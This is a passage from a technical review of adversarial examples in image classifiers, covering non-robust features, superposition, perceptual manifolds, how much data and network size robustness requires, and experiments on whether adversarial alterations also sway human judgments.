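The network in the third row became fairly robust without adversarial training, though much less robust than one trained adversarially. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training pictures, not only on the training method or the architecture.

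The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from on their own:

1. The researchers trained an ordinary network.
2. They chose a wrong target category for each picture by moving one place along the list of categories, so the target for every deer was "dog".
3. They attacked each picture, with a change no larger than 0.5, until the network assigned it to the target category.
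4. They labelled the picture with the target category. To a person, the result was a set of deer labelled "dog", and so on for the other categories.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

The new network got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. In another version, with randomly chosen target categories, accuracy was 63.3%. With larger photographs of nine kinds of animal, accuracy was 64.4% in the first version and 87.9% in the version with random targets.

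To recognise real dogs, the new network must have learned something from the attacks that also occurs in ordinary photographs of dogs. These results would be hard to explain if the attacks exploited only quirks of the first network, because learning to associate those quirks with "dog" would not help the new network recognise a real dog. If it had learned what people see in the pictures, it would have called real deer dogs and scored close to zero.

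The explanation also accounts for why an attack computed for one network often fools others: networks trained on similar photographs would learn many of the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that the ones that learned more from the mislabelled pictures were also easier to fool with attacks computed for the original network.

### Objections and later tests

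In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in 2019, Goh asked whether the new network might have learned from faint traces of robust features. When target categories are random, the visible content of a picture doesn't predict its label. An attack towards "dog" may make the picture very slightly more like a dog, in ways people could see if the changes were larger, and a network can learn from that. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% on the version with random targets, so the objection is partly right. The same test reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, on the version that labels every deer "dog", so that version is better evidence that networks can learn from non-robust features.

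Nakkiran showed that not all adversarial examples contain useful features. He designed an attack that moves one network towards a wrong answer while keeping ten similar networks at the right one. With changes to each picture limited to 8/255, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but had the intended effect on a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with mislabelled pictures, a network trained on his adversarial examples classified 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack.

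Nakkiran's experiment with black and white pictures shows another way fragility can arise. He gave 10% of 10,000 training pictures the wrong label and trained a network until it matched 99.9% of the labels. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 was then enough to reverse the network's answer on almost every test picture. The network had been robust after only one pass through the data, before it fitted the wrong labels. These pictures contain no faint pattern that predicts the label, so the cause must be overfitting.

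In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples don't come from useful features. They say they meant their original paper to claim only that fixing faults like overfitting won't remove the ones that do. They also note that Nakkiran's examples don't fool other networks, and that other networks learn nothing from them, which supports a link between whether examples fool other networks and whether those networks can learn from them.

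*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports that a network can learn to classify ordinary pictures from a training set of unaltered pictures that are all mislabelled. Wallace regards the experiment with attacks as a special case of learning from another network's errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that those errors can contain useful information. If a network mistakes green pictures for frogs, a second network can learn from its labels that frogs tend to appear against green backgrounds. People can see this cue, so learning from mislabelled pictures doesn't by itself show that a feature is invisible. The evidence for invisible features comes from how little the attacks change the pictures.

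A later objection is that non-robust features might be useful only for one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used networks trained on labelled pictures to make sets of pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then trained new networks on each set by four methods: using labels, matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. To see what the new networks had learned, they trained a simple classifier on those networks' features.

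For each of four training methods, Li and colleagues divided the accuracy achieved with robust or non-robust features by the accuracy achieved with the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Attacks computed for a network trained by one method also rarely fooled networks trained by another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular training method and not "real" features. This conclusion depends on how they define a real feature, because a pattern can predict the label in new photographs even if a network trained without labels doesn't learn it.

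They also found that networks gained little robustness from the rebuilt "robust" pictures when trained on them by other methods or tested with stronger attacks. This result weakens Ilyas and colleagues' first experiment more than their second.

Of the explanations here, the one based on non-robust features best fits the argument from inductive bias. Photographs contain both robust and non-robust features, and networks use both, while people seem to rely on the robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as imposing a prior on which features a network may use, and say that researchers will need to build "human priors" into training to make networks robust. Li and colleagues found that the training objective, one source of a network's bias, also affects which non-robust features the network learns.

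But people may ignore these features because of limited perception rather than preference. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough to detect them, or that people can't combine fine details spread across a whole picture. If so, these limits would protect people, and a network with sharper input would need some other protection. Adversarial training, which makes a network give up useful features, reduced ordinary accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8% in the table above. A network that discards information may also need more pictures to learn from.

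### Features that share neurons

A network may also be vulnerable because of how it stores features, even if the features are sensible. Many researchers think networks represent more features than they have neurons, which they call *superposition*. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the neurons' activity, and with more features than neurons, the directions can't all be perpendicular. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others. This usually causes little trouble, because only a few features are active at once and the network can learn to filter out weak signals.

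Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this interference. If a picture activates other features by amounts $\delta_i$, and each overlaps with a target feature by $\epsilon_i$, the target's activity changes by

$$\sum_i\delta_i\epsilon_i.$$

Suppose the target feature represents whiskers and overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. An attacker who activates all 100 by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the whisker signal from each, for a total of 1.0. The network then responds as though it had detected whiskers. An attack like this needn't resemble whiskers, which may be why adversarial changes often look like noise. The calculation is similar to Goodfellow and colleagues', but here the small effects come from overlapping features as well as from many pixels.

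To test the idea, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The networks stored more features when the features were active less often. Across 30 networks trained with different levels of feature activity, those that stored more features were generally more vulnerable to attack. Vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposing pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored, and the average overlap between features was about twice as large in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

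The evidence from real networks is weaker. Nobody knows exactly which features a ResNet-18 has learned, so Gorton and Lewis used a second network to rewrite its activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. This worked better for more robust versions of ResNet-18, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. An average of 126 features were active in the last group of layers for ordinary pictures, and 351 for pictures altered by a strong attack. Gorton and Lewis couldn't directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet-18, so they have not shown that it makes real networks vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it.

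Superposition and non-robust features may be connected. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces interference. On average, the dropped features overlapped more with other features than the ones the network kept did.

If superposition is an independent cause of adversarial examples, it weakens the argument from inductive bias. A network that had learned only the cues people use could still be vulnerable if it stored too many of them in too few neurons. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the trade-off may be unavoidable, because superposition lets a network do the work of a larger one.

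### The space of pictures a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues look beyond photographs to everything a network would accept as a cat. Their *perceptual manifold* for a category $c$ is the set of all pictures that a network assigns to it with high confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM}=\{x\in[0,1]^D \mid p(c\mid x)>p_0\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in a picture, and the threshold $p_0$ is 0.9 in most of their experiments. To find members of this set, they start with random noise and repeatedly change it to increase the network's probability for the category, until that probability reaches 0.9.

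They use the *participation ratio* to measure how widely these pictures vary. It is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squares of the variances in each direction. Sorscher and colleagues use the same measure of dimension for a network's features. For example, three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of only 2, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

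The ratio was about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, close to the maximum of 3,072, and about 10 for natural photographs from one category. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the estimate was more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for the photographs.

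CLIP gave similar results, although it learned from captions instead of fixed categories. Salvatore and colleagues counted a picture as matching a text if their similarity was at least 0.6, a strict threshold because natural photographs typically score only about 0.3 for a simple description. The participation ratio was over 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for the meaningless text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The pictures for both kinds of text looked like noise. CLIP can therefore give a high similarity score to a text and a picture that people would see as unrelated.

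Why would a set with more dimensions make attacks easier? Salvatore and colleagues consider a set shaped like an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the space of pictures. The average squared distance from a random picture $x$ to its surface is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2,$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ measures the ellipsoid's average radius. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In the $d$ directions that the ellipsoid extends in, part or all of that difference disappears, but it remains in the other $D-d$. With 3,072 numbers, the first term falls from 510 for a 10-dimensional set to 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. The second term adds something if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the picture. In their simulations, the total fell from about 500 to about 50.

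That distance is still large for an attacker. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3, so this simplified model doesn't by itself explain why such small changes succeed. The measurements on real networks provide better support, because the distance approached zero for the networks with the highest dimensions. Also, an attacker only has to make a wrong category the most likely one, which is easier than making the network 90% sure of it.

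Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks generally had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and random pictures were further from them. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250. One network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognisable pictures of horses, dogs and deer, with ratios between 80 and 140 for those categories. Another, with a robust accuracy of 43% and ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, still produced pictures that looked like noise. A network can therefore resist many attacks while assigning a vast range of meaningless pictures to object categories.

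The figures for people and networks are less directly comparable than they appear. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the figure for people from natural photographs, but people also recognise cats in drawings, in silhouettes and under heavy noise. They would still see a cat after almost any change of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, and such changes can be made in all 3,072 directions. By the strictest definition of dimension, the set of pictures that people accept as cats therefore has all 3,072 dimensions too.

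The participation ratio is less sensitive to small changes like these. If photographs have a ratio of 10 and a total variance of $V$, adding independent noise with the same total variance raises the ratio only to about $(2V)^2/(V^2/10)=40$. Noise alone is thus unlikely to bring the human figure near 3,060, though the other kinds of picture that people accept might raise it further.

The sampling method itself should also produce some correlation between dimension and robustness. The researchers started from random noise, which already varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, a small change is enough to make it 90% sure of "cat", so the resulting pictures are still mostly the original noise. A robust network requires larger changes, so its pictures have more in common. Measuring only the natural photographs that a network accepts as cats would probably give a low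 dimension, close to the human one.

These problems cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence, since people don't see cats or bedrooms in the noise. They also make it harder to tell whether a high-dimensional perceptual manifold causes a network's vulnerability or is another way of describing it. The high dimension reflects an inductive bias, because ordinary training photographs don't determine how a network classifies noise. But this bias concerns images unlike any in the training data, so changing which cues a network uses in photographs might not correct it.

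## How much data robustness requires

Ordinary training photographs leave much of a network's behaviour undetermined, so an obvious remedy for adversarial examples is to train on more photographs. This has some theoretical support, because in some problems any learner needs many more examples to resist attacks than to classify unaltered pictures. Yet children are good at recognising noisy pictures, despite having seen far fewer images than the most robust networks.

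Part of the explanation is that the theory concerns robustness to attacks, while the experiments with children tested robustness to distortions. The theory also assumes a learner that starts out knowing nothing about which differences between the categories matter. A single example can be enough to make a learner with a strong and correct inductive bias robust to attacks.

### A problem in which robustness needs more examples

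Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed an artificial problem with two categories, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Each picture consists of $d$ numbers,

$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma g,$$

where $\theta$ is the average picture of the first category, $-\theta$ is the average of the second, and $g$ is random noise. The numbers in $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise.

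A simple learner can reverse the sign of every picture from the second category and average all $n$ examples:

$$\hat w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i.$$

The classifier assigns a new picture $x$ to the first category if $\hat w\cdot x$ is positive. One example is enough for 99% accuracy on unaltered pictures if $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

Now suppose an attacker can change each number by up to $\epsilon$. Unless $\epsilon$ is very small, the guarantee of 99% accuracy for the same learner requires about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, times a constant. Schmidt and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$ and

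$$n\le c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

where $c$ is another constant, then no learner of any kind can expect to be right much more than half the time under attack. Pictures with 100 times as many numbers therefore need roughly ten times as many examples for robustness, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

In the proof, the attacker knows everything the learner knows. After a few examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta$ is the average, scaled down to allow for noise. If every number in that estimate is smaller than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from pictures in the first category and add it to pictures in the second. The learner then has no information about how the categories still differ.

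Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap with real pictures. A network with adversarial training learned to classify CIFAR-10's training pictures correctly even under attack. On test pictures, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% with one. The network had enough capacity to be robust on its training pictures, but that robustness did not generalise to new ones.

They also analysed a problem in which every number in a picture is either 1 or −1. A linear learner again needs many more examples to become robust. But a learner that first rounds each number to 1 or −1 needs only one example, and the rounding undoes any attack that changes each number by less than 1. When the researchers built a similar step into a network for handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, the network needed significantly fewer training pictures to become robust. The step made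 no significant difference on CIFAR-10. These results are direct evidence that a built-in bias can replace data, but only if it suits the pictures.

### Replacing examples with prior knowledge

The lower bound for the first problem assumes that $\theta$ could point in any direction. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that a learner with prior information about $\theta$ might need fewer examples. They don't work out a numerical case, but the following calculation shows how large the effect can be.

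Suppose each picture has 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10, every number in $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 7.4. The learner averages its examples, but here it has only one. For a new picture from the first category, $\hat w\cdot x$ averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 3,060, so the learner is right about 84% of the time.

An attacker who can change each number by 0.25 lowers this score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values in $\hat w$. Because $\hat w$ is mostly noise, that sum is large, and the score drops by about 4,580. The average score falls to −1,500 and accuracy to 31%.

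Now suppose the learner already knows that $\theta$ is some combination of 20 specific directions. It can discard the part of its example outside those directions, which keeps all of $\theta$ but only 20/3,072 of the squared noise. The average score is still 3,072, but its standard deviation falls to about 480 and the attack can lower it by only about 790, so the score stays well above zero for almost every picture.

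| Learner | Examples | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | 1 | 84% | 31% |
| No prior knowledge | 5 | 98% | 75% |
| No prior knowledge | 20 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| Knows 20 directions containing $\theta$ | 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Assumes 20 directions chosen at random | 1 | 53% | 8% |

The last row shows the effect of a wrong bias. A learner that restricts itself to the wrong directions discards almost all of $\theta$ and does worse than one with no prior knowledge.

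The table shows only how averaging performs. With the constants in Schmidt and colleagues' proof, the lower bound rules out robust learning from one example only when each picture consists of nearly four million numbers, so it doesn't exclude a better method for pictures this small.

The lower bound is therefore compatible with children needing little data. The previous section estimated that natural photographs of one category vary in only about 20 dimensions, so knowledge of this kind is conceivable, though a learner would have to know which dimensions matter. The calculation is the same whether that knowledge came from evolution or from years of looking, and it shows that a prior can replace examples, but not that children have such a prior.

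### Pictures without labels

A learner may also be able to replace labelled examples with unlabelled ones, which a child gets in abundance. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with a method called *robust self-training*:

1. They trained an ordinary network on labelled pictures.
2. They used it to label a larger set of unlabelled pictures.
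3. They gave a second network adversarial training on both sets.

In Schmidt and colleagues' first problem, robustness through self-training provably needs only as many labels as ordinary accuracy does, and the additional examples can all be unlabelled. This works even though some of the computed labels are wrong. In the case above, the learner with one example labels 84% of new pictures correctly. If it averages the new pictures using its own labels, the correct labels contribute $\theta$ and the wrong ones $-\theta$, which leaves about $0.68\,\theta$. The noise shrinks as pictures accumulate. By this calculation, one labelled picture and about 50 unlabelled ones would give roughly the same robustness as 20 labelled ones.

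Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 55.4% for the best comparable method to 62.5%, and accuracy without an attack rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Even with only 8,000 of the labels, the network was more robust than one trained on just the 50,000 labelled pictures.

They tested how much the missing labels mattered on photographs of house numbers, for which they had 531,000 additional labelled pictures. Training on the basic set of 73,000 gave a robust accuracy of 75.3%, against attacks half as large as those on CIFAR-10. Adding the other pictures raised it to 86.0% without their labels and 86.4% with them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, unlabelled pictures gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled pictures gave. *Adversarially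 Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion.

Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment still used labels indirectly. Most pictures in the collection they drew on fell outside the ten CIFAR-10 categories, so they used a classifier trained on labeled pictures to select those that looked like members of the categories. Irrelevant pictures reduced the benefit, but a set in which only half the pictures were relevant still helped.

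A more serious limit on the comparison with children is that the unlabelled pictures helped only because a program attacked them during training. When Carmon and colleagues used the same pictures in ordinary training, the network reached 96.4% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one. Nobody alters what a child sees in this way, so if people resist such attacks, they must have acquired that resistance differently.

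### How large a network has to be

A network may have enough data and still be too small to use it robustly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by a network's *Lipschitz constant*, $L$. If the picture changes by some amount, the output changes by at most $L$ times that amount, so a small $L$ means that small changes have small effects. They prove that a network with $p$ weights that closely fits $n$ pictures of $d$ numbers each must have, apart from constants and logarithms,

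$$L\ge\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A network can fit $n$ training examples with about $n$ weights, but it needs about $nd$ to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, that would be about 150 million weights instead of 50,000.

The proof is easiest to follow with random labels. In a space of many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to take opposite values on pictures with opposite labels. The chance that one particular function fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to be likely to fit all the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

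The theorem requires that the labels be partly random and that the network fit them more closely than this randomness should allow. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training earlier could avoid the conclusion. They also assume *isoperimetry*, which means that smooth functions of the pictures rarely stray far from their average. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that without this assumption, a number of weights proportional to $n$ may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) surveys later work that has extended the law to the penalties usually used to train classifiers.

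Bubeck and Sellke suggest, in a discussion they call "highly speculative", that robust networks for ImageNet may need 10 to 100 billion weights, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. The estimate depends heavily on $d$. They replace the number of values in a picture, about 200,000, with an effective dimension roughly a hundred times smaller, because real photographs vary in fewer ways. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With their count of 14 million pictures, that would give only 560 million weights, a size existing networks had already reached. They warn that such estimates of dimension may be too low for this purpose, so the law doesn't yet give a reliable target for network size.

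The law also gives only a minimum size. A network that meets it may still be fragile, and adding training pictures raises the minimum. The law matters to the argument about children because it implies that a network's size, as well as its data or bias, could limit its robustness.

### Generated pictures and the current record

Researchers now get most of their additional training pictures for CIFAR-10 from programs that generate them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this can go. They gave adversarial training to networks with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss. For generated pictures of perfect quality, it is

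$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains. Poorer pictures raise $E$, so a larger quantity can't fully compensate for them.

According to the formula, earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their training sets. Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this with a network of 79 million weights. Its smaller size let them train it on more pictures with the same amount of computing as an earlier network of 267 million weights, which made it about one percentage point more robust.

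Their best network was trained on 500 million samples, about seven in eight of them generated. It classified 93.68% of unaltered test pictures correctly and had a robust accuracy of 73.71% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with changes of up to 8/255. Another of their networks, trained only on generated pictures, reached 71.7%, slightly above the previous record of 71.07%. The programs that generated the pictures had learned mainly from CIFAR-10's photographs, so some of the gain probably came from the programs' biases about what other pictures of the same categories would look like.

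Bartoldson and colleagues' network still appears to hold the record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks on the leaderboard for this size of attack, the newest from 2024. The best published robust accuracy has risen by about 27 percentage points since 2018, when it was 47%, but the training set has grown from 50,000 pictures to hundreds of millions. The best network was trained on 500 million samples, about twice the number of fixations that Huber and colleagues estimated for children aged four to six, and it has learned only ten categories from tiny pictures.

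Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$. An extrapolation across nearly nine powers of ten could be badly wrong, and it assumes that training methods and architectures don't improve. Even so, data and computing alone are unlikely to solve the problem of robustness soon.

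To investigate why accuracy is predicted to level off below 100%, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. They were right about 64% of the time on average, roughly 25 percentage points less often than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have recognised every picture the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

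Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the three people and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, mostly failed to find the labelled object. In 39% of these, the attack had produced an image that the network and most of the people put in the same wrong category. The usual test counts the network's answers in these cases as errors, although the original label no longer fits the picture.

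Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 percentage points. The comparison favours people, though, because the attacks were computed to fool the network and not them.

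## Whether people are fooled too

Researchers often assume that adversarial attacks wouldn't work on people. That assumption is a large part of why adversarial examples look like evidence that networks see differently from people.

The claim that people are fooled too can mean that an altered picture nudges people's choices towards the attacker's category, that people can work out which wrong label a network will give, or that people misclassify the picture themselves. Experiments firmly support the first claim. They support the second only for pictures with visible clues to the label. They support the third for fairly large changes computed with adversarially trained networks, but not for the small changes that fool ordinary networks.

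### Small shifts in people's choices

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on pictures of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. They altered each picture to make ten networks at once mistake one member of a pair for the other, because an alteration that fools many networks is more likely to fool a new one. They also gave the networks an extra first layer that blurred the picture as the eye does, with more blur farther from the centre of gaze.

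Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by masks, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. That is four times the usual limit of 8, and people could see the changes on the screen.

Any visible pattern might cause mistakes by making a picture less clear, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. The upside-down version had the same contrast, but it changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed the data and estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

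In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, a participant had to call an aeroplane either a cat or a dog, after the researchers had altered the picture towards "dog" by up to 40 on the same scale. For all three pairs, people chose the category the picture had been altered towards more than half the time, which a loss of clarity can't explain. The effect was clear only when they answered quickly.

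People generally recognised the altered pictures correctly when they had unlimited time. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked 50 people to tell the cats from the dogs, the participants got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% for the upside-down control. The researchers acknowledge that changes this large may hide the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, which could account for some of the original effect.

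Their own main experiments used smaller changes, of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16. A participant saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the copy that looked more like a cat, for instance. Three experiments, each with about 390 people, compared different pairs:

- In the first, the photograph really did show a cat. One copy had an alteration that made networks more confident of "cat", and the other had one that made them less confident.
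- In the second, the photograph showed something else. One copy had an alteration towards "cat", and the other had the same alteration flipped from left to right.
- In the third, one copy of an unrelated photograph had an alteration towards "cat" and the other had one towards "truck". The researchers asked in some blocks which copy was more like a cat, and in others which was more like a truck.

People chose the copy that the networks favoured about 54% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The third experiment is the most convincing because people's answers changed with the question even though the pictures were the same, so they can't simply have been picking the clearer or the more distorted copy.

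Even a change of 2 had a tiny but reliable effect. In the third experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time. If they guessed whenever the alteration did not decide their choice, it decided only about 4% of their choices. A network not used to compute the attack made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time, so by the same reasoning the alteration decided about 71% of its choices. People also made few mistakes when they had to name what was in a single altered picture, even with changes of 16, so the alterations slightly influenced their judgments of resemblance but rarely changed what they thought the picture showed.

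The type of network also mattered. In one experiment, 396 people compared alterations of the same size computed with transformers and with convolutional networks, and they more often chose the transformers' version as looking like the target. The transformers had a slightly higher cue-conflict shape bias (46.9% versus 41.7%), and their alterations followed the edges in the photographs more closely. This suggests that attacks affect people more when the network relies on cues closer to the ones people use. But the evidence is limited, because the experiment compared only two groups of networks, and the strength of the edges predicted people's choices only weakly.

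### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of them, they asked participants to "think like a machine" and guess which label a network had given to a picture. Participants could look at each picture until they answered.

Most of the experiments used abstract patterns or coloured static that a program had evolved until a network classified them with high confidence as, for example, a bagel or a robin. The others used handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of solid objects with a misleading texture.

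Zhou and Firestone reported that between 81% and 98% of people agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that these percentages don't measure how often each person agreed. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the network about once, so two matches are enough to count as better than chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this method, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network.

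Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement from the same data:

| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: guess the network's label out of 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Abstract pattern: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
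| Coloured static: find the picture that fits a label, out of 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: choose the wrong digit, out of 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with a noisy corner: network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Solid object with a misleading texture: network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

People chose from 48 labels and agreed with the network on about five of the 48 pictures. None of the 335 participants agreed with it on as many as half. A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement. For example, the picture the network called a chain-link fence looks like one. People agreed with the network no more often than chance on 21 of the pictures.

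To find out what people were basing their choices on, Dujmović and colleagues showed ten of the patterns to 200 new participants, with four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the network labelled one pattern with a glowing orange curve a volcano, and people had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which fit the curve. The network was more than 99% confident of its answer with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

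The researchers picked those rival labels by eye because they were tempting, so the test is biased against finding agreement with the network, just as random labels bias it the other way. Someone who narrows a pattern down to a few glowing orange things has still found a clue that the network may also use, but can't get from that clue to the one label the network assigns with high confidence. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues generated new pictures that look like TV static, and people couldn't match any of them to the network's label more often than chance.

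Zhou and Firestone don't claim that people recognise objects in these pictures. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. An ordinary classifier can't distinguish looking like a dog from being one, because it has to pick the label that fits best. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda, even if "gibbon" were one of only two choices.

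### Changes computed with robust networks

The largest effects on people come from attacks on networks that have had adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered pictures using several versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how much adversarial training they had received. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds without a visual mask, and asked them to choose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

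The alterations had a size of at most 30, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of that size doesn't stop people from recognising a picture, and two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But 30 is large by the usual standards for attacks. Spread evenly, it changes each value by about 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, while an attack with the common limit of 8 per value has a size of at most 12.

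Alterations computed with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the alterations were computed with the best robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, with the same limit on the size of the change, did not have this effect. The results were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so they don't depend on a very short glimpse.

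It's debatable whether these people made a mistake, because the original label may no longer fit the altered picture, as with some of the attacked pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. If an alteration gives a dog the visible features of a cat, someone who answers "cat" may be right about the new picture. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people and robust networks respond to some of the same features than that people are easily fooled. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that adversarial training steers networks away from patterns people don't use.

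Later studies use these shared features to predict and change how people classify images. *L-WISE* (2024) reports that a robust network's score for the correct category predicts how often people misclassify a photograph, and that altering the photograph to raise the score makes it easier for people to recognise. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures of digits generated near the boundary between two of a network's categories. People disagreed about what these pictures showed, and networks adjusted to match people's answers could then generate pictures that shifted those answers.

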